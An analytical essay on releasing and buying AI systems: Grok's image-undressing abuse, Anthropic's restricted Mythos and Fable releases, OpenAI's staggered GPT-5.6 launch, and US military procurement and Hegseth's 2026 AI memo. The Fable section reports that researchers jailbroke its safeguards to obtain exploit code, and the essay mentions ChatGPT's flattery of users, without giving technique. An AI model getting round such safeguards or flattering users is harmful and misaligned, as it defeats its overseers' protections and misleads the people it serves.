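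A tester who asked Grok to undress the people in a few photographs could have discovered within minutes that it would do so. The danger was also well known. Websites that undress women in photographs had existed for years, and in January 2024 X itself had temporarily blocked searches for Taylor Swift after fake sexual images of her spread there. A model can't determine who has consented, but X knew which account had posted each photograph and which account was asking to change it. Letting people alter only photographs they had posted themselves would have stopped much of the abuse, though some users would have got round the rule by uploading other people's pictures.

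Outsiders noticed the problem within two days. By 31 December, the AI detection company Copyleaks was reporting about one non-consensual image a minute in the part of the stream it watched. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, but took until 14 January, another two weeks after outsiders noticed the problem, to announce that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. At CCDH's rate, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images.

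Governments responded faster than usual. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok. Others demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X. CIR concluded from data on the abuse that even basic safeguards could reduce it, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the delay in adding them.

X's change did not help people whose images were already circulating. South West Londoner reported that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. Outside researchers can't always study such images. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked an attempt by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, to study non-consensual images on the site, which he says are a problem well beyond Grok.

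### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered dangerous, and said it did not plan a general release. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as looking for flaws in their own systems and staging attacks on them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

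This came close to stating an intended use because it named the users, the task and the setting. It set no threshold for how often the model could be wrong, but it included something that could be counted.

Anthropic reported in its 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious.

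Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those flaws and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be serious. More than a third were therefore either not real or less serious than the model had rated them. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, has also questioned whether the flaws credited to Glasswing are as severe as Claude's ratings suggest.

The most useful lesson was that flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched only 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic expected more patches soon and acknowledged that it had probably missed some, but concluded that defenders were now short of people to check and fix flaws rather than ways to find them. It began to shift its support from finding flaws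 to repairing them. A laboratory test could not have revealed this backlog, because it depended on how much time maintainers had. Anthropic learned about it within seven weeks from about 50 partners and the maintainers it had contacted.

Restricting access also has drawbacks. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that giving a model only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release, and that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. The backlog is a strong reason to doubt this, because a public release in April would have given attackers the same tool while most of the flaws it could find remained open. But the advantage that restricting access gives defenders is temporary. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many of its rivals would have comparable models within six to 12 months.

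On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

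### Claude Fable and the US government

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic may have completed its safeguards during that week, but it had not published a test they had to pass, so outsiders could not check.

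The public version, Claude Fable 5, used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to the Glasswing partners with fewer restrictions. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable, which are separate AI systems that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead. In effect, this gave Fable a crude operational design domain and a way to detect requests outside it. Anthropic set the boundary cautiously, and the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

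Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expected some harmless requests to be blocked at first and told Fortune (2026) that it would improve the safeguards after launch. This is also iterative deployment, but the early mistakes mainly affect customers, such as a biologist who loses some time because a weaker model answers. Grok's images affected women who had never used the product.

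On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It retrained a classifier to block the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though this also caused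 more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the order on 30 June (also reported in Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), and public access returned the next day.

This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor. But if its comparison with other models is accurate, the order removed a product from everyone for almost three weeks over an ability that people could get elsewhere. Some of the defenders using Mythos 5 also lost it for at least two weeks. The quick shutdown supports the claim that developers can withdraw a hosted model at once.

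The government had published no standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, and the industry had none either. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting one. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover it

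If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have scored the Amazon report within days and perhaps kept the model running while Anthropic fixed the classifier.

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. President Trump had also signed an executive order that month on voluntary early access for the government, for up to 30 days before a wider release.

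On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had already been showing the model to the government for a month, and planned to add more companies the following week and release it broadly within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that it was unclear how officials decided which customers qualified. The preview limited who could use the model but, unlike Glasswing, had no publicly stated intended use. The delay gave the government time to look for threats, but outsiders could not know which findings would have extended it.

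In October 2026, Anthropic opened an expanded restricted-access programme, in which security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access depending on their work. It also moved the Glasswing partners into this programme.

### Which problems needed a release

| Release | What the developer had specified | Who found the problem | Time to correct it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Known faults and forbidden content, but no intended use | OpenAI, as well as families who sued | Nearly three years for mental-health crises | New tests and protections for teenagers |
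| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A rule against flattery, but no test for it | Users, after some testers had expressed doubts | Five days | Flattery tests, and behaviour problems can block a launch |
| Grok image editing, December 2025 | Terms against non-consensual sexual content | Outside researchers, within two days | 16 days | No editing of real people into revealing clothes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Named users and defensive tasks | Anthropic and its partners, within seven weeks | Most reported open-source flaws unpatched in late May | More help with repairs, then wider access |
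| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Topics that a weaker model handles | Amazon researchers, within three days | 19 days, with the model offline | Stricter classifier and a draft severity scale |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Approved customers, but no public criteria | No specific fault made public | Not applicable | Government preview before wider release |

Tests before release would have caught the flattery, the undressing of photographs and much of the poor handling of distress. The developers had already identified all three problems in writing. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy, X had terms against non-consensual images, and OpenAI acknowledged at GPT-5's launch that its mental-health benchmarks needed work. Developers can't test everything, and the right test is easier to name after a failure, but these companies didn't need a billion users to learn what to test and should have made passing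 those tests a condition of release.

Developers did learn other things from real use. OpenAI could hardly have learned in a laboratory that people would increasingly turn to ChatGPT for personal advice. Anthropic had to send bug reports to real maintainers to learn that they could not keep up, and it needed programmers using its models to learn how often its classifiers would interrupt ordinary work. Still, a few dozen organisations were enough to reveal the patching backlog, and a few thousand programmers would probably have been enough to measure the false alarms.

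Emotional attachment to a chatbot is harder to study on that scale because it may take months to develop and may depend on the user's other relationships. A company could follow several thousand volunteers for a year, with a comparison group, and set in advance the level of harm at which it would change the product. However, ChatGPT's default model changed several times in 2025, so the company would probably replace the model long before the trial ended.

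## Buying before requirements are defined

A government buying an AI system, unlike a person using a chatbot at home, can write down what it needs before it pays, and it usually has testers and lawyers to enforce what it wrote. Procurement officials call this written statement a requirement and use it to judge both the bids and what the supplier delivers. Public bodies have still bought a good deal of AI without written requirements, sometimes because they were in a hurry and sometimes because the AI came inside a product they wanted for another reason.

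### What a requirement does

Suppose a state housing agency wants software that reads 200,000 applications for rent relief a year and records each applicant's income. One supplier charges $400,000 a year for a system that gets 3 percent of incomes wrong, and another charges $900,000 for one that gets 1 percent wrong. The cheaper system makes 4,000 more errors a year, so the more expensive one is worth the extra $500,000 if the average error costs more than $125. The agency may well put the cost higher, since a family can lose its home over a misread payslip. It can then require that no more than 1 percent of incomes be wrong, which rules out the cheaper system.

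The agency can use the same figure to test the finished software. Officials can run it on 1,000 old applications whose correct incomes they know, and accept it if it makes no more than 15 mistakes. Software with a true error rate of 1 percent will pass about 95 percent of the time, and software with a rate of 3 percent will almost always fail.

Under the US government's standard terms for commercial purchases, a supplier may deliver only what conforms to the contract. The buyer can demand that anything else be repaired or replaced or, failing that, get a lower price. But if the housing agency had asked only for "AI-powered application processing", software that misreads 3 percent of incomes would conform, and the agency would owe the full price. The agency also needs the right to repeat its test, because the supplier may replace the underlying model halfway through the contract.

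A requirement doesn't have to tell the supplier how to do the work. American buyers use three kinds of document, which differ in how much they leave open:

| Document | What the buyer writes | Example for the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of work | The tasks and the method | Scan each form, run text-recognition software, and have a clerk check every tenth form |
| Performance work statement | The results and how to measure them | Record incomes within two days, with no more than 1 percent wrong |
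| Statement of objectives | The goals, leaving bidders to propose the measures | Pay the right relief sooner and wrongly refuse fewer families |

Even a statement of objectives should lead to something testable, because the winning bidder's proposed measures go into the contract.

### AI that nobody asked for

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies and 44 related contracts and agreements the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the sample can't show how common any problem is. But officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they had trouble defining requirements and contract terms.

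In some cases, agencies acquired AI without having a requirement for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs federal buildings and does much of the government's buying, bought software to track maintenance of facilities and equipment, and the supplier included a customer-service chatbot as an extra. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) acquired medical software with AI features in a similar way. GAO says this route gives agencies new features quickly, but warns of unexpected costs and of "model drift", in which a model becomes less reliable over time.

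A poor answer from a maintenance chatbot may waste ten minutes of a building manager's time, which is not worth delaying the software over. Errors in medical software can be more serious. If a hospital buys medical AI without writing down how many cases it may miss, the supplier has not broken a promise when the AI misses some.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help draft plans that prepare local communities for natural disasters. Its officials had deadlines they couldn't meet by awarding a new contract, so they placed an order under an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. They then found they couldn't require the supplier to test the system after the award to improve its planning features. FEMA had retired the project by February 2026, though GAO doesn't say why.

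Another FEMA project used AI to assess damaged buildings from aerial photographs. Officials found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwellings, and expected it to be less accurate in regions missing from its training data. They told the supplier about these limitations but kept no record of them, so other FEMA staff using the same contract might have had to discover them independently. The officials also hadn't secured the rights to share the model's output with state and federal partners, who help with disaster recovery.

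The best-known case is Maven, a military program that analyses imagery to pick out potential targets for people to assess. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials later told GAO that they could not hold suppliers accountable for the work due each week. They have since added performance requirements to the follow-on contracts, and they gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones.

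Maven offers evidence both for and against defining requirements before buying. The program survived its vague beginning, and its officials may have learned what to require only by working with the early versions. GAO doesn't estimate what the missing requirements cost or how much time the Pentagon saved by skipping them. However, even a provisional list of weekly deliverables would have given officials some leverage over the suppliers, and writing one needn't have taken long.

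Two other cases show that buyers can turn down an AI system when they have a standard to compare it against. VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

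### The complaint about delay

Officials also told GAO that the ordinary purchasing process is too slow for AI. VA leaders said that awarding a contract under the normal federal rules can take two years, including up to a year for approvals, and that by then what the agency is buying is no longer innovative. Staff on an Army AI project objected to the traditional practice of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI.

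The complaint is fair, but it concerns more than requirements. The VA leaders blamed market research and contract approvals. FEMA's planners knew what testing they wanted and couldn't require it only because a new contract would have taken too long, so a faster award process might have given them a better contract. Agencies also lack people who can write requirements for AI. Officials on a VA project that helps assess benefits claims said they struggled to decide how to score the bids because they had too few technical experts.

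### Federal guidance and one-dollar chatbots

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tried to make buying AI both faster and more careful in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB strongly encourages agencies to state the results they want, and prefers objectives and performance statements to statements of work that may contain needless restrictions. Agencies must test proposed systems as far as practicable before choosing a supplier.

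OMB is stricter about what happens after the award. Contracts must let agencies monitor and evaluate a system regularly. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data that the supplier can't see and that resembles the data the system will handle in use. OMB also encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. Most of these terms would have helped FEMA's planners.

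It is too early to tell how well the guidance works, because it covers contracts that agencies advertised from about the end of September 2025, and every contract in GAO's sample is older. The guidance has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system, so it probably wouldn't cover an intelligence office translating intercepted calls. It also exempts common commercial products, such as word processors, that have AI built in but serve substantial other purposes. That exemption might cover the unrequested chatbot in the maintenance software, depending on how widely the software is sold.

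GSA has meanwhile made AI much easier to buy. In April 2025 it launched OneGov to negotiate deals for the whole government, and in August it announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to agencies for $1 for the first year, and Google charged 47 cents.

When a supplier offers a chatbot at a very low introductory price, an agency has little reason to compare bids and can't put pressure on the supplier by withholding payment. The agency therefore loses the usual occasions for writing a requirement, although a wrong answer to a benefits claimant does as much harm as it would under an expensive contract. Cheap access can still be a sensible way to learn what staff would use a chatbot for, provided the agency writes a requirement before it renews at the full price. By then its staff may depend on the product, which weakens its position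 in the negotiation.

GSA runs performance tests on the models in USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots. It tests them over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. The results help an agency choose between models, but they don't replace testing the models on its own work. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't yet exist.

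### Missile defence without fixed requirements

The Pentagon bought systems without settled requirements long before chatbots existed. In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created the Missile Defense Agency and exempted its work from the normal requirements process. The agency would field whatever the technology allowed and then improve it. That December, President George W. Bush ordered the first defences into service from 2004. The main one used interceptor rockets in Alaska and California, meant to hit long-range missiles in space.

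The agency lowered the first interceptor into its silo in Alaska in July 2004. By then the system had hit its target in five of eight attempts, but those tests used a slower stand-in rocket and a target that carried a beacon. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to leave the ground. The kind of rocket already in the silos didn't hit a target until September 2006.

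The agency then began installing a newer version of the part that strikes the target, which missed in both of its 2010 tests and didn't succeed until June 2014. The system as a whole had cost about $40 billion by the mid-2010s and had hit 12 of 21 targets by the end of 2023.

Supporters of the early fielding had a reasonable case. North Korea test-launched a long-range missile in July 2006, and an unreliable defence may be better than none if the alternative is losing a city. But without a required hit rate, nobody can say whether 12 hits out of 21 is a pass or a failure. The military can also fire several interceptors at one missile. If each has an independent 57 percent chance of hitting, at least one of four will hit about 97 percent of the time.

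Interceptor failures may not be independent. Investigators traced the second miss of 2010 to vibration that upset the guidance unit, a weakness common to interceptors of that design. If four interceptors had the same fault, firing all four could be little better than firing one. A requirement for the whole system, such as stopping a single missile 95 percent of the time, would have forced the agency to investigate shared faults before filling the silos.

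### The F-35 and "fly before you buy"

The F-35 fighter had detailed requirements from the start, but the Pentagon began production long before it had tested the aircraft against them. Lockheed Martin won the development contract in October 2001, the first test aircraft flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon started ordering production aircraft in 2007.

In 2011, the hook that the Navy's version of the F-35 uses to catch a cable when landing on a carrier missed the cable in all eight of its first trials, and engineers had to redesign it. The Pentagon didn't approve full-rate production until March 2024, after it had finished operational testing. By then, Lockheed had delivered about 1,000 aircraft. In 2012, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice".

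The expected cost of developing and buying the F-35 fleet rose from $233 billion for 2,866 aircraft in 2001 to about $396 billion for 2,457 in 2012. The cost per aircraft rose from about $81 million to $161 million, partly because of inflation. Early production accounts directly for only a small part of the rise, since the Pentagon estimated that fixing aircraft already built would cost about $1.7 billion. Overlapping production with testing wasted money and left pilots with unfinished aircraft, but waiting for testing to finish would not by itself have made the F-35 cheap.

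The Pentagon broke the principle of "fly before you buy", which David Packard, deputy defence secretary from 1969 to 1971, promoted after a run of expensive failures. The F-16 was an early success. Two companies built prototypes, pilots flew both in 1974, and the Air Force chose the winner in January 1975. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the military is supposed to do operational testing, which checks how well a weapon works in realistic conditions, before full-rate production or deployment. Testers usually use aircraft or vehicles from a small first batch.

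Much of the reason to define requirements before buying hardware is the cost of rebuilding units already made. That reason is much weaker for AI, where the main reason to wait is that a quick correction can't undo some harms, such as a strike on the wrong building.

### The case for buying fast

When the Pentagon has not rushed to buy, it has often been very slow. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. At that pace, a programme started when ChatGPT was released in late 2022 would deliver its first version to soldiers in late 2034, and a detailed specification written in 2022 would by then describe outdated technology.

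Detailed specifications can also be wrong from the start, because users often don't know what they want until they have tried something. The military's Software Acquisition Pathway, introduced in 2020, responds to this problem. A programme first delivers a basic working version, then improves it in short cycles as users comment. In November 2025, the defence secretary ordered a wider overhaul. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the order creates executives who each oversee several programmes and can move money to the systems that are working. Scorecards will press officials to award contracts and deliver products faster. *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green, 2026) describes another part of the overhaul, a policy of looking for a commercial product first.

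An executive can move money to the systems that are working only if someone has defined what counts as working. As CFR describes them, the scorecards measure speed, which is easier to count than whether a system works, and officials may pay more attention to what they are scored on. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets even shorter deadlines.

Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, argue that testing is not to blame for delays in military acquisition, and that former acquisition leaders have traced many of them to too little testing and price control. Toh and Gledhill are campaigning for stricter rules, but GAO's audits partly support their argument. GAO describes testing as a "canary in the coal mine" that reveals earlier problems, often starting with an unrealistic plan, and programmes then report that testing has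 delayed them.

GAO doesn't defend the old process either. It criticises the military for testing late and in a fixed sequence, and recommends four practices that it found in leading companies:

- involve testers when planning the purchase
- test repeatedly during development
- use "digital twins", which are computer models of the actual equipment
- collect users' opinions throughout

GAO looked at eight weapons programmes, and officials on nearly half of them said they had not asked testers for advice when drawing up their purchasing strategy. Air Force testers said it had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation to get a contractor's models and data. If they had been involved earlier, they could have asked for these in the contract. Planning tests before the purchase can therefore save time, and that is also when the buyer has most influence over the supplier.

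GAO also favours "user agreements", which the software pathway already requires. The people who need a system and the manager buying it agree on who decides which features it must have and when it is ready. The list of features can change every few weeks, but somebody is always responsible for it. These agreements are a large improvement on the early Maven contracts and take very little time.

### How armed forces are adapting

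Other countries face the same pressure. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares how Ukraine, the United States and Britain are speeding up procurement. It cites the F-35, which the military conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011, as an example of slow buying, though critics of haste can cite the aircraft too.

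Ukraine has gone furthest in buying before requirements are defined. In April 2023 its government set up Brave1, an agency that connects soldiers with makers of new technology. Military units can now buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and ground robots. Ukraine needed cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery, and drones that could finish an attack on their own when Russian jamming cut the link to the pilot. An advantage could disappear within months as the enemy adapted, so a two-year procurement would have been too slow.

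This works partly because the units that order the drones also use them. A unit that orders a bad drone finds out within days, loses a cheap machine and can order a different one next time. Buyers get no such signal when a mistranslated phone call causes them to miss a threat. Suppliers reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 will fund or market their products, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how the review works. The Ukrainian experience is strong evidence for fast buying when failures cost little money and are obvious to the buyer, but weak evidence for other purchases.

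In 2023, the United States started the Replicator initiative, modelled partly on Ukraine's drones, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Officials bought through agreements that avoid the usual federal purchasing rules. Toh and Gledhill, citing GAO, report that the value of such agreements across the Pentagon grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

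Britain adopted a new procurement model in 2024 that limits equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. Programmes are meant to deliver a "minimum deployable capability" early and improve it later, an approach known as spiral development. In November 2025, the Ministry of Defence began piloting an "AI Model Arena", which tests suppliers' models against the ministry's own benchmarks. If those benchmarks resemble military tasks, the arena could help buyers check suppliers' claims without slowing every purchase.

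Goussac and Boulanin think states can buy quickly and still meet their legal duties, which for many states include reviewing whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. They want procurement officials to ask whether a task needs AI, keep some independent ability to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. They also recommend that militaries write "explicit, testable and contractable" requirements before inviting bids, and that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates.

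They acknowledge that working more closely with suppliers may let companies shape what the military asks for. That risk is greatest where the supplier knows far more about the product than the buyer does, as with most general-purpose AI. Their evidence is mainly public documents, interviews and a workshop, and they couldn't establish how far any state had built its principles into faster procurement. Their recommendations are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a military can follow them while buying as quickly as Ukraine does.

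### What flexible requirements can settle

Flexible requirements work well when a buyer is unsure what users will find useful. The buyer doesn't have to decide years in advance where a button should go, which file formats an analyst will want, or whether a language model will do a job better than older software. Users can try a version and say what is wrong with it, and a bad guess delays the project by a few weeks. The buyer can also leave the method open, since the housing agency doesn't care how the software reads a payslip if it gets the income right.

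Users can't tell a supplier whether a system is good enough until someone has decided what that means. In 2018 the US Army chose Microsoft to develop augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, in a deal worth up to $22 billion. The Army had plenty of feedback from soldiers, but four years later, according to Toh and Gledhill, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials still hadn't set the minimum level of user acceptance the headset had to reach. By October 2025, the Army had spent $1.5 billion and had not settled on an effective prototype.

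Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked for similar gaps in the rules themselves. They made up a hypothetical AI system that would combine images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and worked through the planning documents the Software Acquisition Pathway requires. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each of five concerns, they judged whether the rules gave a programme office explicit, partial or no guidance.

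The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, they gave explicit guidance only on testing, and even that depended on the office finding and using separate guidance on AI. Guidance was partial on the other four concerns: data, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. For example, the rules call for monitoring after purchase but don't fully specify how far the system's performance may fall before it must be retrained. One analyst made all the ratings, and the study covers the content of the documents rather than the outcomes of real programmes. Still, more frequent releases would not fill the gap Lugo and Davis identify, because the office could release a new version every week without ever deciding when to withdraw one.

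Rare errors are also hard to find in short cycles. Suppose the intelligence office receives a new version of its translation model every two weeks and checks 300 calls each time. If the model makes a dangerous mistake in 1 call in 10,000, each check has about a 3 percent chance of catching one. Over a year, the office would check 7,800 calls and have about a 54 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake, but the supplier might already have replaced the version that made it.

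The people a system harms are not always its users. If the software is slow, analysts will complain and the supplier will fix it. But if soldiers raid a house because of a bad translation, the developer learns what happened to the people inside only if the military investigates and passes it on. A buyer can therefore safely let users and suppliers change most of a requirement as they learn, but should treat the limits on harm differently. An official outside the programme could set those limits before the first version goes into use, and the programme would need that official's written approval to loosen them.

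## The Pentagon's 2026 orders: new models in 30 days, for any lawful use

On 9 January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, created a board that can waive requirements to get AI to troops faster. The board could also waive a limit on harm that an official had set beforehand, unless Congress had written it into law. The board is part of a strategy set out in a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth's stated aim is an "AI-first" fighting force.

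### What Hegseth ordered

The orders range from data centres to hiring. Four of them affect whether anyone specifies a system before deploying it:

- Officials must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this is "a primary procurement criterion" for buying models.
- A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
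- Every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add the wording.
- Officials must measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects the mission, and these measures will mainly decide which systems get more money.

The only other "primary" criterion for buying models is "model objectivity", which Hegseth contrasts with ideological "tuning". He gave officials 90 days to write benchmarks for it. A supplier could meet both criteria with a model that mistranslates Arabic phone calls. A unit can add its own accuracy requirement, but the memorandum doesn't call for one.

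Hegseth also told officials to "eliminate blockers" to a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever delays testing, but critics take it to mean that testing is itself a blocker. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the critics' reading because "other" suggests that testing is one of those policies.

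Some of the orders would help a careful buyer. They give each of seven priority projects a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a demonstration due within six months. Program managers must also design systems with components that others can replace, which would let a unit restore an old model if a new one failed.

Hegseth's premise is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The memorandum applies this premise to all uses, though it may well be true of some and false of others. With a model that drafts memos, the Pentagon risks losing some working hours if it adopts the model slowly, and getting some flawed memos if the model is slightly misaligned. Both risks are much larger for a model that helps choose targets, and nobody can say which is greater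 without knowing how often the model errs and what capabilities the enemy has.

### The case for speed

The best-known argument for the policy is that rivals won't wait. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is a good reason to hurry with systems that would matter in a war, but a weaker reason to hurry with office software.

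Another argument is that the old process produced equipment nobody wanted to use. Two months before the memorandum, *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) mentioned radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. Plummer, a former defence official and army officer, wants the people who rely on a system in combat to decide whether it is trustworthy. They would ask whether it works with a poor connection, reduces their mental load, and fails gracefully rather than catastrophically.

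Hegseth shares Plummer's faith in operators and wants their feedback "within days not years". But Plummer also wants Congress to require a formal assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production or operational use. The memorandum requires no such assessment. Operators also notice some faults more easily than others. A soldier knows when a radio overheats but may not know when a translation is wrong.

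Deploying new models quickly can also make a system safer, because newer models often make fewer mistakes. Suppose the intelligence office translates 10,000 calls a month, and its current model makes a serious error in 200 of them. A new model would probably do so in only 100, but there is a one-in-five chance that it handles the local dialect badly and does so in 800.

| Choice | Expected errors in the first month | Expected errors in each later month | Total for the year |
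|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 200 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Switch at once and never test | 240 | 240 | 2,880 |
| Test for a month, then use the better model | 200 | 120 | 1,520 |
| Switch at once, test during the first month, then use the better model | 240 | 120 | 1,560 |

On these numbers, a 30-day deadline does almost no harm if the office tests the model on its own calls and can go back to the old one. Switching without ever testing is worse than not switching, and Hegseth set a deadline for deployment but not for testing.

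The deadline does little harm here because an older model was already doing the job. If the new model does something no software did before, such as recommending which buildings to strike, the office has no earlier version to fall back on. The model's errors in the first month then add to the total, unless people doing the same task would have made as many.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, has the most users of any of Hegseth's priority projects. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a critical opinion piece, quotes an email to staff in which Hegseth called it "a giant step toward mass AI adoption". The January memorandum describes its purpose as putting leading models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian personnel, at every level of classification, without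 specifying any tasks they would use the models for.

*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) covers the site's growth in the six months from its launch to mid-June. By early July it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and in September Graham reported more than 2 million in a single week. These counts may not be comparable, since Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users and other reports don't. The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The office that runs the site has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office and plans to add more models (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*).

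GenAI.mil is a great success by Hegseth's measure of usage, partly because senior officials have urged staff to use it. Popularity can also be misleading, as it was when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Hegseth also asked for measures of mission impact, which would be far more informative if officials counted mistakes as well as time saved.

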